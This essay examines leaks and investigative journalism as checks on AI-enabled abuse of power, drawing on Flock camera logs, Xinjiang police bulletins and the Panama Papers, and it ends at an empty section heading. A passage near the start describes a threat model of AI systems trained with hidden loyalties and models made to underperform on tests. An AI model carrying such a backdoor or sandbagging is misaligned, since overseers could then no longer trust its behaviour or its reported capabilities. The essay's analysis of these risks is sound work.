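# Leaked records and investigative journalism as a check on the abuse of AI

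## What is a leak supposed to check, and what does it need to work?

Leaks and investigative journalism are among the ways the public learns about uses of artificial intelligence (AI) that governments and companies would rather keep quiet. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published secret Chinese bulletins about a police data system in the Xinjiang region that used AI to pick out "suspicious persons". According to one bulletin, the system produced 24,412 names in one week of June 2017, and officials put 15,683 of those people in internment camps.

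The case belongs to *AI-enabled abuse of power*, which means the use of an AI system by people in authority, in a state or a company, to do what the law or their mandate forbids, or to escape the limits on them. The definition leaves out a fraudster who clones a voice, because he holds no such authority. It also leaves out an honest error by a badly built system, though outsiders may struggle to see the difference, since an official can always blame a deliberate choice on the software. The part about escaping limits matters most where the state writes its own law. In that same week of June 2017, the Xinjiang authorities brought 706 people into the criminal process by formal arrest and sent about twenty-two times as many to camps.

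In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), the campaign group Privacy International tried to find out how intelligence agencies use AI. It concluded that they probably use it to map relationships, follow movements and identify targets, and that they do so almost entirely in secret.

### Three forms of abuse

The most familiar abuse of AI is using it on the public, to watch people, score them or choose targets among them. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang drew on data from checkpoints, face-recognition cameras and spyware that police made some residents install on their phones. It flagged people for ordinary behavior such as praying daily, traveling abroad or often using their own back door.

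A recent American example is harder to judge. In January 2026 the technology news site 404 Media obtained internal material from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations, which it reported on in *ELITE*. The material concerned a tool from the data company Palantir that maps potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. ICE uses it to find places where many people it might detain could be living. The agency has legal power to detain people for deportation, so the tool is not an abuse in itself. Whether ICE abuses it depends on facts in the agency's own records: whom it puts on the map, what data it uses, and what agents do when the address is wrong.

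Someone in authority can also secretly alter an AI system so that it serves one person. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) calls this a secret loyalty and compares the system to a spy who appears to work for an institution while serving somebody else. In its scenario, a chief executive orders a company's AI workers to build the next generation of systems with a hidden loyalty to him or her. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, until the systems reach governments and armies. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that this would take far more capable AI than existed then, and that the deceptions people could train into models at the time were basic and easy to discover.

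A cruder kind of tampering came to light a month later, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began making statements about "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) recounted that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", made in the early hours of 14 May, to Grok's *system prompt*, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user speaks to it. The company had given the same explanation for an incident in February. It never disclosed who made the change or how, according to DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Nothing public shows that the change served one person's interests, and it was clumsy enough that xAI had to explain it within two days. Still, somebody had rewritten the instructions of a chatbot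 in public use, and outsiders had only the company's word for what happened.

In the remaining form, which is the hardest to recognise, a few people keep AI capabilities to themselves. Forethought worries about AI that outdoes human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Companies would have good safety reasons not to release such a system. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access to it on grounds of productivity, and a head of state could do so on grounds of national security. The people with access might also instruct the model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underrate it.

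AI developers already commonly restrict access to their models' capabilities for innocent reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that only trusted testers would at first get the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). On 5 December, its rival Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly and were withholding their methods. Neither case is an abuse, but outsiders can't distinguish a capability withheld out of caution from one withheld for advantage without a record of who used it and for what.

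### Records and the people who release them

A *leak* is the release of non-public records to outsiders without the consent of whoever holds them, as when a clerk photographs an internal memo and sends it to a newspaper. A *whistleblower* is an insider who reports wrongdoing to a superior, a regulator or the press, such as a nurse who tells an inspector that the hospital bills for operations it never performed. Whistleblowers sometimes leak records, but the nurse may never hand over a document, and a leaker may be an outsider, such as a thief who posts a company's email online.

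Reporters can get some records lawfully, without a leak. A *public records request* is a legal demand, under a freedom of information law, for documents held by a public body. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* relied on one. Its reporters asked the police of Danville, Illinois, for search records from Flock, a company whose AI-enabled roadside cameras read licence plates. Police from around the country could search Danville's cameras but had to type a reason, and some typed "immigration" or "ICE". ICE itself had no contract with Flock, but the reporters counted more than 4,000 state and nationwide lookups that local police had made at the request of federal agencies, as an informal favour to them, or with a possible immigration focus.

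Danville released a *log*, an automatic record of what a computer system did, when, and for whom. The list of calls on a phone is a log. The *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term more broadly, as a record of events within an organisation's computing assets.

Two further terms concern proof that a file is genuine and unchanged. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Under the American standard, NIST's *FIPS 180-4*, any change to the file will almost certainly produce a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same one. Software sites often print the hash beside a download so users can check that their copy is intact. Similarly, a reporter who records a file's hash on the day it arrives can later show that nobody in the newsroom altered it.

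A hash does not reveal who made the file. To show that, the author needs a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can make and anyone can check with the matching public key. The signer typically computes the file's hash and combines it with the secret key. The checker recomputes the hash and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the file. Phones do this whenever they install an update, to make sure that it came from the manufacturer. NIST's entry for *digital signature* lists what the method provides: proof of origin, proof that the content is intact, and a way to prevent the signer from later denying having signed. A signature does not keep the content secret or show that it is true. The method also works only if nobody has broken the mathematics behind it. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the cryptography in which their models found weaknesses,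 so the public does not know whether it includes any signature schemes. The newer American standards, built to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses.

### Six steps from record to consequence

For a record to check an abuse, six things have to happen:

1. A person or a machine makes a record of what happened.
2. Whoever holds the record keeps it.
3. Someone who takes no part in the abuse can reach it.
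4. The record gets out.
5. Readers understand it and show that it is genuine.
6. A body with power, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament, acts on it.

The Xinjiang bulletins passed the first five. Officials recorded the weekly counts and circulated them to police and party officers around the region, so many people had access to them. ICIJ obtained the bulletins, and more than 75 journalists in 14 countries worked on them. Making sense of a leak can take far longer than obtaining it. Reporters spent more than a year on the Panama Papers, a leak of millions of documents. Investigative work also requires an unusually high standard of proof, according to the review of 44 studies by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI). Reporters start from a hypothesis or an accusation and must then confirm or weaken it with evidence. To check the bulletins, ICIJ consulted linguists and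 James Mulvenon, a specialist in classified Chinese documents, who found that they matched every official template he had seen. The Chinese government, which had power over the camps, called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news".

A failure at any one step is enough to stop the rest. Suppose a police officer uses a plate-reader network to follow a former partner. The software logs each search, the department keeps the log, a clerk releases it on request, and a reporter confirms that it is real. If the officer typed "investigation" as the reason, all that work yields a few lines that look like thousands of others, and no police chief or prosecutor has grounds to act. (A patient reporter might notice one officer searching for one plate forty times, but only if the released copy shows the plates.)

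404 Media's *Police Told to Be As Vague as Permissible* reported on advice to officers to be vague about the reasons they enter in Flock. Its *Do Not Mention ALPR Usage* explained that the advice was given because the public could request records of the searches, and that the FBI and the Department of Justice were among those passing the warning on. An essay published by the ACLU of Oregon, a civil liberties group, describes the same weakness in police drone programmes. Some departments publish the time, route and purpose of every flight, but many of the purposes are vague or missing. It is also impractical for the public to request the case file behind every line of a log.

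If each of the six steps works nine times in ten, and the steps are independent, all six work only about 53 per cent of the time. The real odds are probably worse, because someone planning an abuse can choose which step to attack, and the easiest is usually the first. But a large abuse leaves more than one trail. Satellite images, procurement documents and eyewitness accounts had already exposed the Xinjiang camps, and the region's governor acknowledged them in October 2018, a year before ICIJ published the leaked records. The leak added the authorities' own numbers and instructions, which satellites could not supply.

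### What leaks offer, and what they lack

Courts, regulators and auditors have powers that newspapers lack, but each may be unable to act without something the accused controls. A lawsuit needs a plaintiff who knows of the harm. When the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge over Facebook tools that let employers show job advertisements only to men, its lawyer found the victims hard to identify: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." The law professor Katyal, who gives this example in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that trade secrecy makes matters worse. Many algorithms are proprietary, so they are hard to obtain through *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can be made to hand over relevant records. Courts have often refused to let defendants see the source code of software that helped convict them.

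Regulators can only enforce the rules they have, and Privacy International found that even governments that regulate AI keep exempting their intelligence agencies from many of the rules.

Audits by outside experts usually depend on an agreement with the company. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR received unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal data, and in return Anthropic could redact anything non-public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. This is a real safeguard, because readers know that something is missing and roughly what kind of thing. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding misconduct, but a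 company that was could use the same clause to conceal it.

A leak needs no permission from the accused, only one insider with access and a reason. That is why Forethought also worries about leaders who replace their staff with AI systems. Katyal, who sees whistleblowing as a counterweight to trade secrecy, gives the example of Christopher Wylie, formerly of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Wylie risked liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements to describe how the firm had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles for political advertising, and a series of federal inquiries followed. A public records request depends partly on the accused, because the law compels an answer but the body under suspicion writes and redacts it.

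A leak cannot force anyone to release more documents, and it cannot punish anyone. 404 Media's reporting on the Palantir tool relied partly on a leaked user guide, which explains how the tool works but does not record what agents did with it. To learn more, the advocacy group Just Futures Law had to sue ICE for its records, as 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir's ELITE* reported.

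Disclosure can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* describes how a handful of police departments released Flock logs without redacting the licence plates. The logs exposed details of millions of surveillance targets and many active investigations, and a website called HaveIBeenFlocked collected them. Flock threatened the website and limited what the public could get through records requests. Redacting the plates protects drivers, but it also hides whether an officer has searched for the same plate repeatedly.

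Some information should stay secret for a while. If somebody leaked the methods the unreleased models used to find weaknesses in internet cryptography, the public would learn a lot about what two companies can do in private. But attackers would also learn the methods, before either company had finished moving its own systems to the safer standards. Both plan to finish that move in the first half of 2027.

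## How did earlier leaks turn records into accountability?

The Panama Papers, which news outlets began publishing in April 2016, are the best-documented leak to have passed all six steps. Although the leak had nothing to do with AI, it exposed a kind of abuse that reporters would also face with an AI system. The transactions looked routine, and outsiders could not judge them without the private records of the company that handled them.

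The company was Mossack Fonseca, a law firm in Panama that created shell companies for clients around the world. A shell company has no real business of its own. Owning one is legal, but it lets people put a bank account or a house in a name other than their own, which helps if they want to evade tax or hide a bribe.

### From a law firm's files to the front page

Mossack Fonseca needed records to register companies, find directors for them and bill for its services, sometimes for decades. The leaked files ran from the 1970s to 2016, according to Al Jazeera's *Ten years since Panama Papers* (2026). They covered 214,488 offshore entities, by ICIJ's count, and included nearly five million emails, according to ITPro's *How big data analytics helped decode the Panama Papers*. Even so, the firm did not always know who its clients were. ICIJ's *New Panama Papers leak reveals Mossack Fonseca’s chaotic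 scramble* drew on a later batch of the firm's correspondence, in which staff were trying to identify them.

An anonymous source leaked the records to Bastian Obermayer, a reporter at the Munich newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, after writing to him: "Hello. This is John Doe. Interested in data?" Obermayer recalled in ICIJ's *The story that rocked the world* that the source insisted on encrypted messages and refused ever to meet. In the exchange that Worldcrunch republished, John Doe left the choice of stories to the newspaper and gave a motive: "I want to make these crimes public." The public still does not know who John Doe is, or whether he or she worked for the firm.

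*Süddeutsche Zeitung* took the files to ICIJ, the consortium that would later publish the Xinjiang bulletins. ICIJ's director, Gerard Ryle, went to Munich to check them. He and Obermayer already held about a million Mossack Fonseca documents from an earlier source, and they spent hours comparing the two sets. The records matched. A forger would have had to reproduce material that few people had seen. The comparison could not rule out a few false pages among 11.5 million files, so reporters still had to confirm each story separately. They used company filings, property records, court documents and interviews, according to *Under Scrutiny*, from the investigative newsroom network OCCRP.

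Reporters could do little with most of the files in their original form. In ICIJ's *Wrangling 2.6TB of data*, Mar Cabra, who led the consortium's data unit, explained how her team made them searchable. The files came in instalments, some in formats the team had never heard of, and many were scanned images that a computer cannot search. Software first extracted the text from dozens of file types. For the scans, the team used optical character recognition, which turns a picture of a page into text, and spread the job over 30 to 40 rented servers to process many documents at once. The programmers then built an index, like the one at the back of a book, and added a search page designed for librarians.

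About 99 per cent of the data became searchable. A reporter could upload a list of politicians and get back a spreadsheet of matches, including near matches where a middle name separated the first name from the surname.

The firm's client database needed more work, because John Doe had not sent it in its original form. Two programmers used codes in the documents to work out how its parts fitted together. They then loaded it into a graph database, which stores people, companies and addresses as points and the connections between them as lines. A reporter could click on a company to see its shareholders, and on a shareholder to see that person's other companies. Anyone with more technical skill could search for everybody within two links of a given person. This was useful because an owner hiding behind a chain of companies may not appear on the same page as the asset.

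ICIJ could not read all this alone, and finding partners was hard. Some editors at *The Guardian* thought ICIJ had already done the definitive stories on tax havens, although the paper did join. A national American broadcaster was unimpressed even in February 2016, when reporters had already followed $2 billion through offshore accounts to people around Vladimir Putin. More than 100 outlets eventually took part. Their reporters signed an agreement to publish at the same time and shared their findings on a private social network.

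ICIJ kept the files on its own platform, where partners could search them without holding them, and it could cut off anyone's access. Finland's tax authority threatened to raid the homes and newsroom of reporters at Yle, the public broadcaster, unless they handed over the documents. The documents were not there to seize, as Yle's Minna Knus-Galán recounted in ICIJ's *Global headlines and a public reckoning*.

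On 3 April 2016, outlets in 76 countries published stories on the Panama Papers simultaneously, and by the end of the year they had run 4,700. Those figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Gauging the Global Impacts of the ‘Panama Papers’ Three Years Later* (2019), the most systematic study of the leak's impact.

### Two days, fifteen months, ten years

Reporters found that the family of Iceland's prime minister, Sigmundur David Gunnlaugsson, had an interest in an offshore company that stood to gain from the bailout of the country's failed banks. Crowds surrounded the parliament, and within 48 hours he announced that he would step down. No court had ruled against him, but a prime minister who loses the support of parliament and the public can't stay in office.

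Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, stayed in office for fifteen months after the leak. The files showed that his children owned shell companies that held expensive property in London. In response, the Supreme Court appointed investigators, who found that Sharif had not declared a salary that his son's company in Dubai owed him. In July 2017 the court removed him from office on that ground, which was much narrower than the newspaper story. In 2018 an anti-corruption court sentenced him to ten years in prison and fined him $10.6 million over the London flats, but the Islamabad High Court overturned that conviction in November 2023.

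Christoph Zollinger, a Swiss-Panamanian lawyer and former co-owner of Mossack Fonseca, went on trial in Cologne in March 2026, ten years after the Panama Papers were published. German prosecutors linked him to 50 offshore companies and a tax loss of about 13 million euros. They dropped a charge of forming a criminal organisation, and he admitted aiding and abetting tax evasion. The court convicted him in April. ICIJ's *Former co-owner of Panama Papers law firm convicted* (2026) reports a sentence of one year and nine months, served as probation, although he had faced up to seven and a half years in prison. He waived his right to appeal.

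Other cases ended in criminal convictions. In the United States, the accountant Richard Gaffey was sentenced in 2020 to more than three years in prison, and one of his clients also received a prison term, according to ICIJ's *Panama Papers revenue recovery reaches $1.36 billion as investigations continue* (2021). In Zurich, a court convicted four former bankers who had failed to check accounts in the name of a Russian cellist close to Putin. They received suspended sentences and said they would appeal, according to City AM's *Four ex bankers convicted over accounts with Putin-linked man*.

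Governments also changed their laws. Mongolia banned officials and their families from owning offshore companies. The British Virgin Islands, home to more of the companies in the files than anywhere else, made service providers report the real owners to the authorities. New Zealand imposed disclosure rules on trusts that foreigners had set up there, and the number of such trusts fell from nearly 12,000 to just under 3,000 by 2020, though some may have reopened in other countries.

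It is uncertain how much of this the leak caused. Panama made tax evasion a crime in 2019, but by then international bodies had repeatedly blacklisted the country. The tax campaigner Tove Maria Ryding told ICIJ that experts already knew about the problem and that the leak made some reforms "politically realistic". That seems about right, since officials and campaigners already had proposals and the Panama Papers drew attention to them.

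### Why the tallies of recovered tax differ

ICIJ estimates that governments have recovered at least $1.3 billion in tax and fines as a direct result of the Panama Papers. CBC News' *Panama Papers leak has led to nearly $2B in recouped taxes* (2025) gave a higher total of $1.86 billion, and Al Jazeera reported around $2 billion, both crediting ICIJ.

Most of the gap is probably due to currency conversion. CBC News reported $297 million for France and $250 million for Spain, while ICIJ (2025) reported just over $208 million and $175.3 million. CBC's figures for both countries, and its total, are about 1.43 times ICIJ's, which is roughly what a US dollar cost in Canadian dollars that April. CBC did not state the currency, but another Canadian outlet, Milénio Stadium, had converted an earlier ICIJ tally and labelled it as Canadian dollars in *Panama Papers spur billion-dollar global tax windfall,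 with $15M found in Canada* (2019). Al Jazeera may have rounded up the same Canadian-dollar total, since its figures for individual countries are close to ICIJ's in US dollars.

The total also depends on what is counted. Tax officials identify undeclared assets, send a bill, and may then collect some money, with the amounts shrinking at each step. India had examined more than $1.6 billion in undisclosed assets by 2025 and had collected $17.4 million, about one per cent. This comparison makes India look worse than it was, because nobody owes the whole of an asset in tax, but the gap is still very large. ICIJ tries to count only money that governments have received. It leaves out nearly $172 million that Ecuador expects to collect, and when officials gave a range, it used the lower end.

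The tally fell from $1.36 billion in 2021 to $1.3 billion in 2025 because some authorities had corrected their own figures and ICIJ accepted the corrections. It fell even though Sweden's share had grown from $19.3 million to more than $237 million.

Even so, the true sum is almost certainly higher. US authorities never gave ICIJ any information, and Canada's tax agency does not track how much it has collected from these audits. A zero in the table means only that a country has reported nothing publicly, as ICIJ's *Counting the Panama Papers money* (2019) explained.

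### Acquittals, closed registers and a stalled database

In Panama itself, Judge Baloisa Marquínez acquitted all 28 defendants of money laundering in June 2024, including the firm's co-founder Jürgen Mossack, for whom prosecutors had sought the maximum sentence. He and the other founder, Ramón Fonseca, had also been acquitted in a separate case in 2022, according to ICIJ's *Panama Papers trial concludes with all defendants absolved of money laundering charge* (2024).

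The judge found that investigators had not followed due process when they gathered evidence from the law firm's servers, AFP's *Panamanian court acquits 28 in Panama papers trial* (2024) reported. She doubted the data's "authenticity and integrity", according to *"Panama Papers" trial* on the German news site Aussiedlerbote. The world's press had by then treated the same firm's records as genuine for eight years. Journalists can check records by comparing documents and interviewing people, but a criminal court also considers who copied each file, when, and whether anyone could have changed it since. A hash recorded when a file is seized helps to show whether it was changed later. This was hardly an issue in Cologne, because Zollinger admitted the offence.

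Panama's president set up an independent commission under the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the Swiss lawyer Mark Pieth. Both men quit when it became clear that the president would decide whether to publish the findings, and they released their own report that November.

Elsewhere, governments began reforms that were later rolled back. The European Union required its members to open registers of companies' real owners to the public. Then the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about Luxembourg's register, that public access violated the owners' privacy and could put them in danger, and several countries closed their registers to the public. In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required owners to identify themselves to the Treasury for a database. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which were most of the companies the database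 was meant to cover.

Hungary's government promised to investigate, and its tax authority opened two cases but closed both without charging anyone. Canada's tax agency had completed 310 audits by 2025 and filed no criminal charges.

Observers disagree about how much the Panama Papers changed. *The Broken Promise of the Panama Papers, Ten Years On* (Dezenski and Birenbaum, 2026) describes "massive outrage but few meaningful reforms". Transparency International's *Panama Papers* (2026) called the progress uneven and often fragile, and concluded that anonymous ownership had moved rather than disappeared. But Oxfam found that the share of offshore wealth that goes untaxed has fallen substantially since 2016. Researchers attribute this to tax authorities exchanging information automatically, under a standard that governments agreed in 2014, before John Doe's files were public. The leak's clearest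 achievements are the money recovered and the few people who lost office or went to prison. Its effect on the offshore system as a whole is much harder to establish.

### The Pentagon Papers: a victory for publishers

The Pentagon Papers were a secret Defense Department history of American decisions on Vietnam from 1945 to 1967, about 7,000 pages long. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on it, gave most of it to *The New York Times*, which began publishing on 13 June 1971. The documents proved that what officials told the public contradicted what they told each other. In a 1965 memo, a senior Pentagon official weighted America's aims in the war, giving 70 per cent to avoiding "a humiliating US defeat" and 10 per cent to a better life for the South Vietnamese.

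The Nixon administration went to court, and a judge temporarily barred the *Times* from printing more. Ellsberg passed copies to *The Washington Post* and then to other newspapers, so each time the government stopped one, another continued publishing. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three, in *New York Times v. United States*, that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban before publication. The ruling did not protect newspapers from prosecution after they published, and several justices suggested that the government could try to prosecute them.

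So the court ruled only on the publication, not on the conduct of the war. No official lost office for what the documents contained. The most important consequence was indirect. The White House formed a secret unit to stop leaks, and its members burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. That crime ended the prosecution of Ellsberg and contributed to the scandal that forced Nixon to resign in 1974.

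### Snowden: proof that somebody could sue

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave reporters a very large number of its files. The first document that *The Guardian* published, on 5 June, was a secret court's order requiring the phone company Verizon to give the NSA daily records of its customers' calls. The records showed who called whom, when, and for how long, but not what they said.

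The leaked order allowed the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, to show that the NSA was collecting its call records. Four months earlier, the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had spied on them. The ACLU sued within a week of the leak. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the phone records programme went far beyond what Congress had authorised. The following month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to make targeted requests for them.

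The EU's highest court also struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, and the European Court of Human Rights found in 2021 that Britain's bulk interception had violated the right to privacy.

But the NSA kept its power to collect foreigners' emails and messages from American internet companies, and Congress renewed that power in 2018 and 2024. In 2016 Britain wrote many of the powers that Snowden had exposed into an explicit law. A government can respond to an exposed abuse by legalising it, which at least makes the argument public but isn't what most people mean by accountability.

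### The Facebook Files: a company's research on itself

Of the earlier leaks, the Facebook Files come closest to the abuse of AI, because many of them concerned the machine-learning systems that decide which posts people see. *The Wall Street Journal* began the series in September 2021, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company. Reporters learned that Facebook exempted millions of prominent users from some of its rules. Facebook staff admitted in an internal review of that practice, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly."

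Another document, a 2019 slide about Instagram, read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. The slide looks worse without that qualification, and even an authentic document can mislead readers who treat an insider's phrase as a finding.

Besides talking to a newspaper, Haugen filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, and testified in Congress. American law forbade companies to mislead investors and consumers, but not to rank posts in a way that harmed teenagers. Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks of the first story. Congress held hearings but passed no law on the matter in the next two years. In October 2023, after their own investigation, more than forty state attorneys general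 sued the company, by then called Meta, mainly under consumer-protection and children's privacy laws. Haugen's documents helped start that investigation, but the states could also demand records she had never seen.

### What the successes have in common

In all four cases the records were internal and in the wrongdoers' own words. Such records are hard to deny, and they show what people knew at the time, which an outside expert can only infer. The accused often confirm them by accident. The Nixon administration could hardly ask a court to keep the documents secret while claiming they were forgeries. The US director of national intelligence acknowledged the Verizon order a day after *The Guardian* published it. China called the Xinjiang bulletins fabrications, but it did not have to defend that claim before an independent judge.

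The successes also depended on an existing law or authority. Tax offices could send bills under tax codes already in force, and the appeals court could compare the phone programme with a statute that Congress had passed years before. Leaks achieved much less where the conduct was lawful or no one had the power to judge it. This is a serious problem for leaks about AI. The Palantir user guide, for instance, showed no specific violation that a court could rule on.

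Simultaneous publication in many countries is less essential. The Pentagon Papers came out in one country, and the *Journal* first published Haugen's documents by itself. Spreading the material matters most when a government can stop one newspaper. In July 2013 British officials watched *Guardian* staff in London destroy computers that held Snowden's files, but the paper continued reporting from New York, where it had copies. ICIJ's partners had the same protection, and because they published together, no single government could treat the story as a local dispute.

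### Are the famous leaks a fair sample?

These leaks may be famous only because something came of them. If failed leaks had the same features, the features don't explain the results. No register of all leaks exists to settle the matter, but the Panama Papers offer a partial test because one leak reached dozens of countries on the same day.

The Reuters Institute tracked what happened over nearly three years in 88 countries where ICIJ had investigations. Officials at least discussed or investigated the problem in 45 per cent of the countries. A person or company faced consequences in a third, and 18 per cent made a concrete reform. Officials lost their posts in 8 per cent. Journalists faced a backlash in 17 per cent, including dismissals and threats, and the murder of Daphne Caruana Galizia in Malta may have been part of it. Just under 40 per cent of the countries saw no result or only a backlash.

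Every country in the study had access to the same kind of records, and the stories came out together, so neither the records nor the timing can explain why Iceland lost a prime minister while China's censors deleted the articles. The countries differed mainly in who could act on the stories. Wealthy democracies in Europe and North America tended to get reforms, inquiries and penalties, while China, Russia and Turkey saw only backlash. The evidence is imperfect because the stories were more damaging in some countries than in others, and because the Institute relied mostly on ICIJ's own blog, which may have missed results in places with fewer reporters. But the pattern fits the other cases, and I expect better data to make it clearer rather than reverse it.

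The Panama Papers are also a best case, as the Institute points out. It compared its results with James Hamilton's study of more ordinary investigations, which American journalists had submitted for prizes over thirty years. Reporters presumably enter their most successful work, yet fewer than 2 per cent of the entries mentioned a new law, and about 6 per cent mentioned a resignation. The comparison is rough because most of those stories didn't rest on a giant leak, but a typical leak probably won't change the law.

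Counts like these leave out any deterrent effect that exposure may have on people who never appear in a file. Frederik Obermaier, who worked on the leak with Obermayer, told ICIJ that lawyers doing similar work should see the Cologne trial as their possible future. Jonathan Farrar, a professor of tax accounting, drew the opposite lesson from Canada's record, telling CBC News that people would conclude "you'll probably get away with something". Nobody has measured which lesson people took. But a suspended sentence after ten years is a weak deterrent, and a lawyer in Panama has even less to fear.

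## What have leaks and records requests already shown about the abuse of AI?

Leaks and records requests have exposed several abuses of AI, but the results so far have been more modest than those of the Panama Papers. The two best-documented cases date from 2025. One began when a police department in Illinois answered a records request, and the other began when someone leaked internal Microsoft documents.

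### Flock: what officers typed in the box

The police in Danville, Illinois, could release a log of searches by officers from all over the United States because Flock's software lets departments see who has searched their cameras. Any department that uses the cameras can run a "Network Audit", which lists other agencies' searches, according to *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman*, a 404 Media story reprinted by Reader Supported News. A nationwide search therefore leaves an entry with thousands of departments, and one of them may release it even if the searching officer's own department refuses.

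Researchers who asked to stay anonymous because they feared retaliation gave the Danville log to 404 Media. It covered June 2024 to early May 2025, according to Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide*. Searches that mentioned ICE took place under both President Biden and President Trump, but every search that gave "immigration" as its reason came after Trump's inauguration. The reason entered for a search proves little by itself, so the reporters also collected statements from police departments and sheriffs' offices, and based their count of more than 4,000 lookups on both the statements and the log. The Barbed Wire (2025), a Texas news site, independently reviewed the same data.

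Illinois law prohibits the use of plate-reader data for immigration enforcement, as Reason pointed out, so anyone who searched Danville's cameras for that purpose violated it. But the 4,000 searches can't all be counted as unlawful, because some were of cameras in states with no such rule, and an officer who typed "ICE" may have been helping with an ordinary criminal case.

Later that month, 404 Media found a more disturbing entry. *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman* reported that the sheriff's office of Johnson County, Texas, had searched the network for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The officer looked for a month's worth of sightings across 83,345 cameras in 6,809 local networks, including cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, quoted the reason in the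 log: "had an abortion, search for female."

The reporters had unusually good grounds to trust that entry, because it appeared in the records of three unconnected police departments and a forger would have had to plant it in all of them. It was in logs that Rose Terse, a member of the public, had obtained from Yakima and Prosser, Washington, and in the audit report of Mount Prospect, Illinois.

Sheriff Adam King did not deny the search, and told 404 Media that the woman's family was worried about her safety and that his officers were trying to find her. Flock said she had never been under criminal investigation. The log could not show whether the search was a welfare check or a criminal inquiry, since an officer might have typed the same words for either.

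Other records did much more to settle it. EFF obtained documents about the case, and The Record reported that deputies had opened a "death investigation", which led to the Flock search, two weeks after the abortion. By then it was hard to believe that they were racing to stop her bleeding to death. The sheriff's office and Flock had also claimed that officers found a large amount of blood at the scene, which the responding investigator's affidavit contradicted, according to EFF. Court records showed that the police had considered charging the woman with a crime, as reported in 404 Media's *Police Said They Surveilled Woman Who Had an Abortion for Her 'Safety.'*

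The sheriff's office had used an AI tool, Draft One, to help write its report on the case. According to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*, the tool summarised a discussion of "the legal implications of the situation". It is odd for a missing-person report to include such a discussion.

Requests to other departments also showed that a California police department had searched the cameras in connection with an "immigration protest" and that others in the state were illegally sharing their data with agencies elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System*. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that logs from six Texas school districts showed police in other states searching the districts' cameras far more often than the districts did. The schools used the cameras for matters such as speeding on campus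 and vandalism, and there was no evidence that they knew about immigration searches by other agencies.

The first logs had also given an incomplete picture of federal access. Data from three police departments showed that Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency, regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras itself. One of the departments said it had not understood that it was sharing with the agency, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. Senator Ron Wyden then disclosed in a letter to Flock that the Secret Service, the Navy's criminal investigators and a division of ICE had also had access, 404 Media reported in *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network*. In the letter, Wyden called abuses of the product "not only likely but inevitable."

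Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies and introduced safeguards meant to make it easier for police departments to keep their data from them. It now states on its website that it does not work with ICE. But 404 Media later found in public records that, at the end of January 2026, thousands of agencies were still sharing camera data with Florida's wildlife police, who were running searches for ICE. Flock had restricted federal agencies' direct access, but, as in the case that began the story, they could still ask a friendly police force to run a search for them.

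The political effect may last longer. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), Sam Biddle described the backlash against Flock as nonpartisan and saw a chance for a broad pro-privacy coalition. But now that officers have been warned to keep their stated reasons vague, a search like the one in Texas is much less likely to leave such a plain entry.

### Unit 8200 and Microsoft's own books

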